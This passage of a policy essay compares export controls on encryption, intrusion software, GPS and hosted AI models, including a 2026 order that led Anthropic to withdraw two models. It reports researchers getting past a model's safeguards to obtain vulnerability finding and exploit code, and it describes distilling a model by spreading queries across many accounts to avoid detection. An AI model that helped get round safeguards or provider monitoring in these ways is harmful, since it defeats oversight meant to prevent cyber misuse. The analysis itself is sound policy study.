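The government also tried allowing strong encryption if officials could get the keys. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper system, which used an 80-bit cipher and had federal agencies hold copies of the keys, but few customers wanted it.

In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Companies could then export products of any key length, after one review, if the products allowed key recovery, which lets an authorised party obtain the key. For two years they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they committed to developing it. The government dropped the requirement to develop key recovery in September 1998. By then, Diffie and Landau write, customers around the world expected 128-bit keys.

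On 14 January 2000, new US rules removed key length as a major factor in what companies could export. After a single technical review, a company could sell most mass-market products of any strength to nearly all customers. The government kept tighter limits on sales to foreign governments and on equipment for large communications networks, which were the main targets of American interception. That June, the European Union ended most controls on encryption trade among its members and close partners, and the United States relaxed its rules again to match.

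Diffie and Landau give several reasons for the retreat. Online commerce needed encryption, and a bill to loosen the controls passed five House committees in 1999. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which was difficult if the government was discouraging companies from making it secure. Open-source programming also weakened the controls, because the rules assumed that an identifiable manufacturer sold a finished product. If an open-source operating system left the United States without encryption, programmers abroad could easily add it.

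The case for the controls had weakened before the courts could settle the constitutional question. The lawsuits put pressure on the government, but the evidence does not show that they mattered more than commerce or Congress.

### What remains for published code

The published-information exclusion covers written information, software and published AI model weights. Encryption was an exception when responsibility for controlling it moved to the Commerce Department in 1996. Its source code was controlled in electronic form but not in print.

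The January 2000 rules let programmers post encryption source code publicly without prior approval, provided they notified the government by the time they posted it. A company that put the same code into a commercial product had to submit the product for review. Diffie and Landau thought even the notification was pointless, since intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway.

In March 2021 the Commerce Department dropped the notification requirement for published source code that uses standard encryption methods. Programmers must still send a notice if they publish code that uses non-standard cryptography. In general, American developers now face fewer restrictions on publishing encryption code than on selling a finished encryption product to a foreign government.

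### Old export limits in newer servers

When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s the standard for these connections included "export-grade" methods that met the American limits. Many servers still accepted them 15 years after the rules changed, usually so that old software would keep working.

The limits allowed 512-bit public keys for setting up a connection. Public keys need to be longer than ordinary keys because an attacker can solve a mathematical problem instead of trying every value. By 2015 a 512-bit public key was easy to break. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) put the cost at about $100.

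Researchers announced a flaw called FREAK on 3 March 2015. An attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server could ask the server for an export-grade key, and many browsers had bugs that made them accept it. The attacker could then break the key and read or change the traffic. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan scanned the internet to find servers that still accepted these keys.

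| Servers for secure websites | Vulnerable on 3 March 2015 | Vulnerable on 10 March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All servers scanned | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |

LWN reported that the NSA's website was among those affected. A year later, the share of servers with trusted certificates that still accepted the keys had fallen to 1.8 percent.

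Researchers then found Logjam, a similar flaw in the connection standard itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, the paper describing it, reports that 8.4 percent of secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable. Logjam attacks another way of agreeing on a key, in which both computers use the same large prime number. Most of the vulnerable servers used one of two 512-bit primes. After about a week of calculations for each prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about 70 seconds. Threatpost later quoted Adrian's estimate that about 1 percent of servers still supported this export-grade method.

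These figures measure exposure, since an attacker also needed a position on the network and, for FREAK, a vulnerable browser. Nobody has counted the people whose traffic attackers read. But the flaws exposed people in the United States and elsewhere to a weakness the government had intended for its foreign intelligence targets. The weakness remained in use for 15 years after it had served its purpose, though engineers removed most of it quickly once they knew about it.

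### How much delay the controls bought

The encryption controls may have achieved part of what the government wanted, although many accounts treat them as a plain failure. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, conclude that it succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. The National Research Council, which recommended looser rules, found that the controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies offered comparable software with encryption built in. The FBI told the council that the controls might also have slowed the sale of encryption inside the United States.

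On this view, the controls worked because most people accept whatever protection comes with their software. PGP's availability did not defeat the controls if few people went looking for it. A control that let experts encrypt but kept millions of ordinary messages readable could still be very useful to an intelligence agency.

The main difficulty is that encryption was not widely used in the United States either, although Americans could legally buy as much as they liked. The National Research Council thought a lack of interest in security was probably part of the reason, along with the export rules. Diffie and Landau add that encryption was hard to build into communication systems and gave users little benefit until others had it too.

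The controls directly limited exported web browsers for about five years, from Netscape's first browser release in late 1994 until the government allowed general exports of strong encryption in January 2000. They probably delayed strong encryption as a standard feature by a few years, but they can't explain most of the wait for an encrypted web. Firefox users did not load most of their pages over encrypted connections until around the end of 2016, and website owners had other reasons for waiting, such as the cost and trouble of obtaining certificates.

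It is harder to judge whether the delay did more good than harm. The National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it put the minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year. Outsiders also have no way to measure what the NSA learned from messages that would otherwise have been encrypted.

### Intrusion software and the systems that command it

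In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, added an entry concerning intrusion software to their dual-use list, after journalists and human rights groups had reported that companies were selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. Intrusion software evades monitoring tools such as antivirus programs or defeats a device's defences. To meet the definition, it must also extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

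The entry covered systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, as well as technology for developing intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The controls therefore applied to a company exporting a spyware control console to police, but not to a traveller with spyware on her phone.

Such a console does much of the integration. It can prepare an attack, deliver it and manage the infected phones, so the customer doesn't need skilled hackers. The companies that sell these systems also provide updates and support, which gives them and their governments some power over the customer after the sale. In 2016 Italy revoked the general licence of the surveillance company Hacking Team, which then needed permission for each sale outside the European Union. But some suppliers were in countries outside the Wassenaar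 Arrangement, including Israel.

Security researchers objected that the definition also described their own work. They break into systems to find flaws before criminals do, and they prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A licence requirement for "technology" could cover a researcher's explanation of a flaw to the foreign company that makes the software. The drafters had exempted debuggers and some other common programming tools, but not most security tools. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) argues that the wording was also too narrow in places, because attackers can exploit many flaws without running any outside instructions.

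The dispute became public in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the Wassenaar entry. They expressly included products for penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems. They also covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities. Google called the proposal dangerously broad and vague, and security companies formed a coalition against it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also opposed it, although other human rights groups had campaigned for the entry. The department withdrew the proposal that July.

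The United States then asked the other Wassenaar members for changes. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. They also replaced the broad wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", and exempted some software updates. Ruohonen and Kimppa think the boundary remained unclear, because whether an exploit is exempt can still depend on the circumstances.

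The Commerce Department published an American rule on exports of intrusion software in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. The rule requires a licence but exempts most exports. The exemption does not cover most sales to government users in countries such as China and Russia, or any sale in which the exporter has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without their owners' permission. Like the encryption rules of 2000, the 2021 rule depends largely on who the customer is. Officials no longer have to separate attackers' tools from defenders' tools by their technical features alone, but exporters have to know more about their customers.

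These controls do not cover published tools. Metasploit, an open-source framework for building and delivering exploits, does much of what the Wassenaar entry describes, and anyone can download it. A police force that wants to spy on well-defended phones may still need a commercial supplier, because the necessary exploits are scarce and stop working when phone makers fix the flaws. A government can license that supplier's sales and support, but it has no similar control over someone whose needs Metasploit already meets.

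## Degrading or withdrawing a service at its source: GPS and hosted AI models

The operator of a service can degrade it or switch it off at any time, whereas nobody can recall published code. The United States deliberately degraded its GPS signal for most of the 1990s. In June 2026, an American export order led Anthropic to switch off two AI models three days after releasing them.

### How the United States blurred the civilian signal

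In the 1990s the Global Positioning System (GPS) had 24 satellites, which broadcast the time and details of their orbits. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, converts the delay into a distance, and calculates its position from the distances to at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a satellite clock that is wrong by 80 billionths of a second makes the calculated distance wrong by 24 metres.

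GPS satellites sent two signals. Anyone could use the civilian one for free. The Defense Department encrypted the other for authorised users, mainly the armed forces, who got positions accurate to 20 metres or better (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995, *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*, RAND brief).

Under a policy called selective availability, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. *GPS & Selective Availability Q&A*, which the government published in 2000, explains that the policy involved slightly varying the satellites' clock signals and adding errors to the orbital data they broadcast. Both changes followed a code that authorised receivers could use to remove them. The errors also varied in a way that stopped other users from quickly averaging them out. At the standard setting, a civilian receiver was accurate to within about 100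 metres horizontally 95 percent of the time.

The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) lists the typical errors in the distance to a single satellite.

| Source of error | With selective availability (metres) | Without it (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate degradation | 24.0 | 0 |
| Upper atmosphere (ionosphere) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Natural clock and orbit errors | 3.6 | 3.6 |
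| Noise in the receiver | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Reflected signals | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Lower atmosphere | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Combined | 25.3 | 8.1 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares. The error in a position is larger than the error in the distance to a single satellite, by a factor that depends on where the satellites are in the sky. Multiplying the two totals by about four gives the official accuracy figures of 100 metres with the degradation and 30 metres without it.

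Selective availability began on 25 March 1990. The government turned it off that September, as American forces gathered for the Gulf War, and turned it back on in July 1991. According to the National Research Council, the government turned it off because the military did not have enough receivers for its own signal, and the degradation would have misled American troops who were using civilian ones.

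### How a receiver at a known point cancels the error

Civilian users got around the degradation with a technique called differential GPS. An operator sets up a receiving station at a precisely surveyed point. The station calculates its distance from where each satellite should be, compares that with the distance it measures, and broadcasts the difference by radio.

Suppose the true distance from the station to one satellite is 21,000,000 metres and the signal makes it appear to be 21,000,030. The station broadcasts an instruction to subtract 30 metres from the measured distance to that satellite. A ship 20 kilometres away receives the same faulty signal, so its measured distance to the satellite is also about 30 metres too long. After the ship subtracts the correction, the remaining error is little more than the noise in its own equipment.

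The station does not need the military code, nor does it need to separate the deliberate part of the 30 metres from the rest. It also removes most of the natural error caused by the atmosphere. A civilian ship with differential GPS could therefore get a more accurate position than a military receiver without it. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) says the Coast Guard's service was accurate to 1 to 3 metres, while the National Research Council gives about 21 metres for the military signal.

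Corrections lose accuracy with distance and with time. A clock error is the same for every user, but the error from a false orbit or a patch of atmosphere depends on where the user is. Wide-area systems therefore use several stations to work out each satellite's orbital error separately. The National Research Council calculated that without selective availability, a satellite's clock would take about 22 minutes to drift far enough to cause an error of 0.2 metres. The deliberate errors changed much faster, so stations had to send corrections more often, which used more radio capacity. The degradation made accuracy more expensive, but anybody with a serious use for it could still get it.

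Some of the operators were other parts of the US government. The Coast Guard ran radio beacons that sent corrections to ships, because an error of 100 metres is dangerous in a harbour. The Federal Aviation Administration was building a wide-area system for aircraft, and the Army Corps of Engineers was planning a network. Together, the three agencies expected to cover the whole country and beyond. Commercial services already offered accuracy approaching 1 metre in most of the world's populated areas.

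### The 1995 studies

The Defense Department defended selective availability by arguing that its errors took effort to correct. An enemy could buy an ordinary receiver and use it immediately, but differential GPS required extra equipment and skill, and American forces could jam or destroy a local correction station. Officials therefore expected enemies to rely on the uncorrected civilian signal and get less accurate positions.

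The National Research Council replied that an enemy able to operate GPS-guided weapons would also be able to set up a correction station. Such a station was small and cheap, and a team could install it in less than an hour. It would be hard to find if it transmitted at low power or in short bursts. The council also thought 100-metre accuracy was enough for anyone who simply wanted to terrorise a city. It concluded that selective availability was "a strategy that will ultimately fail", and instead recommended jamming satellite navigation in the area of fighting, which would also block differential corrections and signals from Russia's GLONASS satellites.

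Jamming the civilian signal could leave American troops without the encrypted one, because military receivers usually locked on to the civilian signal first and used it to find the encrypted signal. The council thought that better receivers would solve this and that the armed forces could learn to operate under such jamming in less than three years.

Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) were more cautious in *The Global Positioning System*, RAND's full study for the White House. They recommended keeping selective availability as an option until the military had demonstrated other ways to deny GPS to an enemy and the government had consulted its allies. But their analysis of missiles gave the policy little support. Satellite guidance could improve the overall accuracy of missiles such as the Scud by 20 to 25 percent, and most of that gain was available even from the degraded signal. They worried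 more about cruise missiles, and thought that weapons using differential corrections could appear within 12 to 18 months.

They also considered the political argument that the degradation should stay on in peacetime because civilians would otherwise come to depend on the better signal, making it hard to degrade again, even in a war. They thought the spread of differential GPS was making this argument obsolete as well.

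The two studies differed mainly on timing. Neither relied on a known case of an enemy using differential GPS in a weapon, and the National Research Council said that perhaps nobody was doing so yet. The Defense Department may therefore have been right that the extra effort of using differential GPS was still deterring some enemies in 1995. But it was becoming easier to use every year, mostly because of legitimate demand from shipping, surveying and aviation.

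### The switch-off and regional denial

The US Congress pressed for a replacement for selective availability. A provision in its *Defense Authorization Conference Report* barred the Defense Department from using selective availability after 1 May 1996 unless the department submitted a plan that included ways to deny GPS to hostile forces. A 1996 presidential policy, whose text SpaceNews published, set a goal of ending the degradation within a decade.

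President Clinton ended Selective Availability sooner, and controllers set the deliberate error to zero a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May 2000. Existing receivers everywhere became more accurate without modification. At a monitoring station in Erlanger, Kentucky, 95 percent of measured positions fell within 45.0 metres on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. The station had better equipment than most users, whom the government told to expect an accuracy better than 20 metres.

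The government said it ended selective availability because differential services were eliminating the military advantage and because the armed forces had committed themselves to developing ways to deny GPS within a region. Selective availability affected the whole world, so the United States could not degrade the signal over a battlefield without also degrading it for American fishing boats. A jammer affects only receivers within its range, including civilian ones. It also works at the point of use, so the government does not have to decide years ahead who might misuse a receiver.

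The degradation stayed off after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. In September 2007 the government announced it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the feature. According to *Selective Availability*, an official history, this made the 2000 decision permanent and removed an uncertainty that had worried civilian users.

### Galileo and BeiDou

Foreign governments had been uneasy about depending on an American military system. A joint report by the National Research Council and the National Academy of Public Administration, which Lopez covered for FlightGlobal, found that selective availability "sustains foreign doubts about the US commitment" to civilian users. The National Research Council hoped that ending selective availability might prevent rival systems. RAND's researchers thought a true alternative to GPS was unlikely as long as the United States kept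 the service reliable and free.

The United States kept GPS reliable and free, but others built competing systems anyway. Europe's Galileo began offering services in 2016, and China's BeiDou reached worldwide coverage in 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of Galileo, BeiDou and Russia's revival of GLONASS at tens of billions of dollars, and argue that the mere possibility of being denied GPS led allies and rivals to build them.

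Fear of being denied GPS was probably a large part of why other governments built their own systems, but they had other reasons too. China wanted a signal for its own weapons, and European governments wanted a space industry and a system under civilian control. Nobody can say how much smaller these programmes would have been if the United States had never degraded GPS. They have, however, made degrading it less effective, because an ordinary phone can now use several systems and would still find its position accurately.

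### A limit inside the receiver

American export rules also restricted civilian receivers, regardless of the signal they received. For many years a receiver counted as a munition if it could give positions above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometres) while travelling at 1,000 knots (about 515 metres a second) or more. Many ballistic missiles exceed both of these limits, which airliners do not reach. Manufacturers that wanted to avoid the restrictions programmed their receivers to stop reporting positions when both limits were passed. Some receivers stopped after passing either limit, so a hobbyist's slowly rising balloon could lose its position at 18 kilometres.

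Export controls on civilian receivers now depend mainly on speed. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that coordinate these controls, lists receivers designed or modified for airborne use that can navigate at more than 600 metres a second. The American dual-use list uses the same threshold. Stricter controls cover receivers for missiles and for the encrypted military signal.

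A limit of this kind may be only a few lines in the manufacturer's program. The satellite signal still reaches the antenna, and the receiver may still be able to calculate the position that the program withholds. The limit works as long as only the manufacturer can change the program. In a software receiver, a general-purpose radio turns the signal into numbers, and an ordinary computer calculates the position from them. The US government publishes the format of the civilian signal because manufacturers need it, and programmers have written open-source receiver programs that anyone can download and compile without the limit.

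Export rules still apply to a company that sells a fast receiver abroad, but users can build their own without involving a company. A missile's receiver also has to keep tracking the signal during violent acceleration, which takes skill and testing. Most people use whatever receiver comes inside a product, just as most people used the encryption that came with their browser. The limit still stops a buyer who needs a finished product and cannot modify it.

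### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

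The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any export or transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models within hours.

| Date | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to Glasswing partners | Available to the public |
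| 12 June | Off worldwide | Off worldwide |
| 26 June | Licence requirement waived for listed partners and Anthropic's foreign staff | Still off |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back for a set of US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Back worldwide |

The 26 June exemption named the approved partners in an annex and covered their foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether. He said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks itself, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

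### What set it off

A report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had described a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected.

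*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find.

Anthropic later tested this and reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. One was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that an American order to Anthropic could not withdraw. If these tests are right, the reported behaviour provided almost no uplift.

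Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the tests do not show what else a determined user might have got out of Fable by similar means. The government did not publish its evidence. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a purely technical concern. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk that February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that some observers suspected the government was singling the company out.

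### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had often used them to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had not used one to cover every foreigner.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering goods and technology that might reach military intelligence agencies in particular countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave some factual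 basis for that concern, but it found no precedent for applying the regulation to every foreign person regardless of country.

A bigger difficulty is that users of a hosted model never receive the model. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

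Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible reply that access to the model amounts to handing it over, because a user who asks enough questions can train a copy on the answers. The essay finds this argument weak because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology, much as the Law Reform Institute's researchers argue, but the letter did not mention particular answers.

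In a letter on frontier model export controls (2026), released by Representative Liccardo's office, members of Congress also asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the consultation and public notice requirements for emerging technologies. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, had told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the case may end without a final ruling, as Bernstein's encryption case did.

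### Vetted access

Mythos returned first because Anthropic already knew who was using it. In a vetted-access programme, a provider checks an organisation's identity and purpose before giving it a model or feature unavailable to the public. OpenAI did the same on 26 June, when it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

As with GPS in the 1990s, the public gets a reduced version of the system and approved users get the full one. Anthropic reduces Fable mainly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary still gets nothing dangerous. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

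A classifier can block some requests and allow others, whereas selective availability gave a hiker and a missile the same error. Its mistakes still fall mostly on honest users, who far outnumber attackers. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of a million daily requests come from attackers, and that a classifier blocks 99 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. After the June directive, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company acknowledged that ordinary programming and debugging would trigger the new classifier more often.

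Vetting avoids some of these mistakes, because a bank's security team can ask for an exploit without having to get each request past a classifier. It also requires somebody to decide which organisations to approve. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was a reasonable idea but "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". An organisation that isn't approved may have only the reduced model to defend itself against attackers with powerful tools. Woodward and Rogoyski worry particularly about small organisations and allied countries in this position. When Anthropic restored Mythos, the partners it could serve immediately were all American.

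Vetting also does little if an approved user's account is stolen or an employee misuses it, so providers have to watch what approved customers do. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their data from Fable for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It says this has a real downside, since some customers do not want their data kept.

### What a provider can take back

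Anthropic's shutdown was more complete than anything the United States did to civilian GPS. Users of the degraded GPS signal could still find their position to within 100 metres, and a correction station could restore the lost accuracy. Fable's users lost the model entirely. Businesses that had built it into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that these businesses' contracts usually gave them no remedy.

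However, the provider cannot take back code the model has already written for a customer or vulnerabilities it has already found for an attacker. Withdrawal is therefore most useful against a long project that needs the model repeatedly, and least useful against somebody who needed only one answer. A navigation signal is useful only while it is being received, so cutting it off always takes effect immediately.

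Users can also replace a model much faster than a satellite constellation. Galileo took well over a decade to build, whereas a company can switch its software to another developer's model in days if that model is good enough. CEPA, a Washington research institute, published an article saying that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers, and Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* expected some countries to turn to Chinese AI. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. These reactions are plausible, but they came soon after the event and do not show how many customers left.

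How well an open-weight model can replace a closed one depends on the task. The gap may hardly matter for office work, but it was large in tests of hacking. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released that July, on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in widely used browser software. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did on about 20 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got that performance from them.

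Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, cite the June episode to argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of the most advanced AI, and that the United States should regulate it at home instead. Their argument is strong if the aim is to deny access permanently. The official who spoke to Axios described a more modest aim of keeping the model locked down for a few weeks while the government strengthened its defences, whereas GPS selective availability had no such deadline.

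### Copying a model through its answers

Besides switching to a substitute, a rival developer can copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation. It sends the model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of distilling its models.

Distillation resembles differential GPS in that a distiller works only from the model's outputs, without its weights, just as the operator of a correction station worked from the broadcast signals without the military code. In both cases, one capable organisation can do the work and pass the benefit to many others that could not have done it themselves.

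But a GPS correction station could measure and remove the error in each signal because surveyors had fixed its position. A distiller usually has no independent answer to compare with the model's, so its copy may learn the original's mistakes along with its abilities. It also cannot collect training data that the safeguards withhold, such as exploits if Fable refuses to write them. In some subjects, a distiller does have an independent check. It can run a program or verify a proof, and keep only the answers that pass.

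Distillation also takes more resources than a correction station, which a team could set up in less than an hour. A distiller needs a reasonably good model to start from, computing power for the training, and enough access to collect the answers. Every question to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, where unusual patterns may show up, whereas a GPS satellite cannot detect who is listening. A distiller can make the patterns less obvious by spreading the questions across many accounts. A million questions divided among 1,000 accounts over 50 days come to only 20 per account per day, about what a busy office worker might ask. The provider then has to connect the accounts through payments, network addresses or similarities between the questions.

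Once training is finished, the distiller is in a stronger position than the ship was. Differential corrections were useless without a live satellite signal, so jamming GPS defeated them too. A distilled model keeps working after the provider has closed every account that supplied its training data, and the distiller can publish its weights.

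## Hobby drones: rules for products, operators and parts

Many companies sell small drones and drone parts, and most drones keep flying if their maker goes out of business, so no single company can switch them all off. Governments have instead made rules about who owns a drone, what signals it sends and where its parts come from. One large manufacturer also limited where its own drones could fly for a time.

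### What a small drone is made of

Most hobby drones have four propellers, each with its own electric motor. A small circuit board called a flight controller reads motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep the aircraft steady. Autopilot software on the board calculates these adjustments and, in more capable drones, steers the aircraft along a planned route.

| Part | Other uses | How specialised it is |
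|---|---|---|
| Frame | Sheet material and plastic have countless uses | Hardly at all; owners can make their own |
| Motors | Similar motors drive model cars, boats and fans | Partly; many are made for drones |
| Battery | Power tools and electric bicycles use similar cells | Hardly at all |
| Radio and camera | Wireless networks, phones and security systems | Partly |
| Flight controller | Its chips also go into phones and appliances | The board is specialised, the chips are not |
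| Autopilot software | Some programs also steer boats and ground vehicles | Highly, but anyone can copy the free ones |

None of these is a keystone item. Several companies make boards that run the same free software, and a builder who cannot get one motor can usually fit another. The software is the most specialised part, but customs officers will never find it in a parcel. Photographers, farmers and racing hobbyists buy the same parts as soldiers.

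### Registration and the hobbyist who sued

In December 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered owners of small drones in the United States to register. An owner had to supply a name and addresses, pay $5 and mark the aircraft with a number. Those who did not could face fines and up to three years in prison. The rule applied to owners, so shops did not have to check anything before selling a drone or parts.

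Since 1981, the FAA had issued only voluntary guidelines for model aircraft, and in 2012 Congress barred it from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington who represented himself, argued that the registration rule broke this law. The FAA replied that the law had always required aircraft to be registered and that the agency had merely stopped exempting models. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), the D.C. Circuit found the question simple and rejected the FAA's argument because the rule created new duties and penalties for people who had never had to deal with the agency.

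Congress restored the rule later that year in a defence act. In the meantime, the FAA could still register some hobby aircraft, because the 2012 exemption covered only those that met five conditions, such as being flown under a hobby organisation's safety guidelines and with notice to any airport within five miles. Taylor also challenged a separate rule on flying small drones but lost in the D.C. Circuit's *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018). Congress repealed the exemption in October 2018.

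Owners now have to register nearly every drone that weighs more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or is flown for anything other than recreation. Using registration data, the FAA estimated that Americans had about 1.69 million recreational drones and 727,000 commercial ones at the end of 2022.

An unregistered drone flies as well as a registered one, and nobody on the ground can read a number on a flying drone's body. Registration alone therefore helps mainly when the police already have the drone.

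### Remote ID

In January 2021 the FAA issued a rule that makes drones broadcast an identifying number and their position, altitude and speed by a radio signal such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The agency calls this Remote ID and compares it to a digital licence plate. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone or receiver can pick up the signal, but only the FAA's register links the number to an owner, and the public cannot search it.

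GAO's *Drones* (2024), a report for Congress, describes three ways to comply with the Remote ID rule. An operator can fly a drone with built-in Remote ID, which also broadcasts the operator's position during the flight. An operator can attach a separate module, which broadcasts the takeoff location instead of the operator's position. Or the operator can fly without broadcasting in an area the FAA has recognised for this purpose, usually a field that a model aircraft club or school has applied to use.

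The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) exempts home-built aircraft, defined as those "that an individual built solely for education or recreation", from the production standards that apply to manufacturers. It also exempts government aircraft, research aircraft and aircraft of 0.55 pounds or less. A home-built drone that needs registration still has to carry a module if it leaves a recognised area. A drone light enough not to need registration does not have to broadcast at all.

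The FAA had first proposed that drones also report over the internet, such as through mobile networks, but dropped this requirement because of unforeseen practical difficulties. The change made the rule cheaper. The FAA estimated the rule's net costs at $227 million over ten years, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. The change also removed a central record, so a broadcast is preserved only if somebody within range records it.

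In *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), a drone user and a drone retailer argued that the broadcasts amounted to a warrantless search. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, holding that the rule did not authorise searches that violated a reasonable expectation of privacy.

Compliance began slowly. Manufacturers had until September 2022 to comply and operators until September 2023, but the FAA then said it might not penalise operators before 16 March 2024, because many were finding compliance "difficult or impossible". GAO had recommended in an earlier report that the FAA obtain the data it needed to judge its own enforcement. There seems to be no reliable public figure for the share of drones that comply.

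The police were even less ready. The local forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance on using it. An officer who picked up a drone's number had to ask one of the FAA's law enforcement agents for the owner's name. The FAA had 25 such agents in January 2024, roughly one for every 100,000 drones, and they also worked on drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours, which all seven police agencies that discussed the matter said was too slow.

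The FAA was building a link to its register, and the Department of Homeland Security was building the application police would use to access it. Neither had a timetable, and the FAA could not begin testing its link because the application did not exist yet. Late in 2024, when people across the north-eastern United States were reporting mysterious drones, local police still could not search the register themselves, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*.

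### Geofencing, and why DJI removed it

The Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker, used to build a stricter control, called geofencing, into its products. The drone compared its satellite position with a map of restricted places such as airports, prisons and nuclear power plants. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* explains that a DJI drone inside a restricted zone would not take off, and that one approaching from outside would slow down and hover at the edge. Geofencing needed no police officer, radio receiver or register, and it stopped people who did not know they were near a restricted place.

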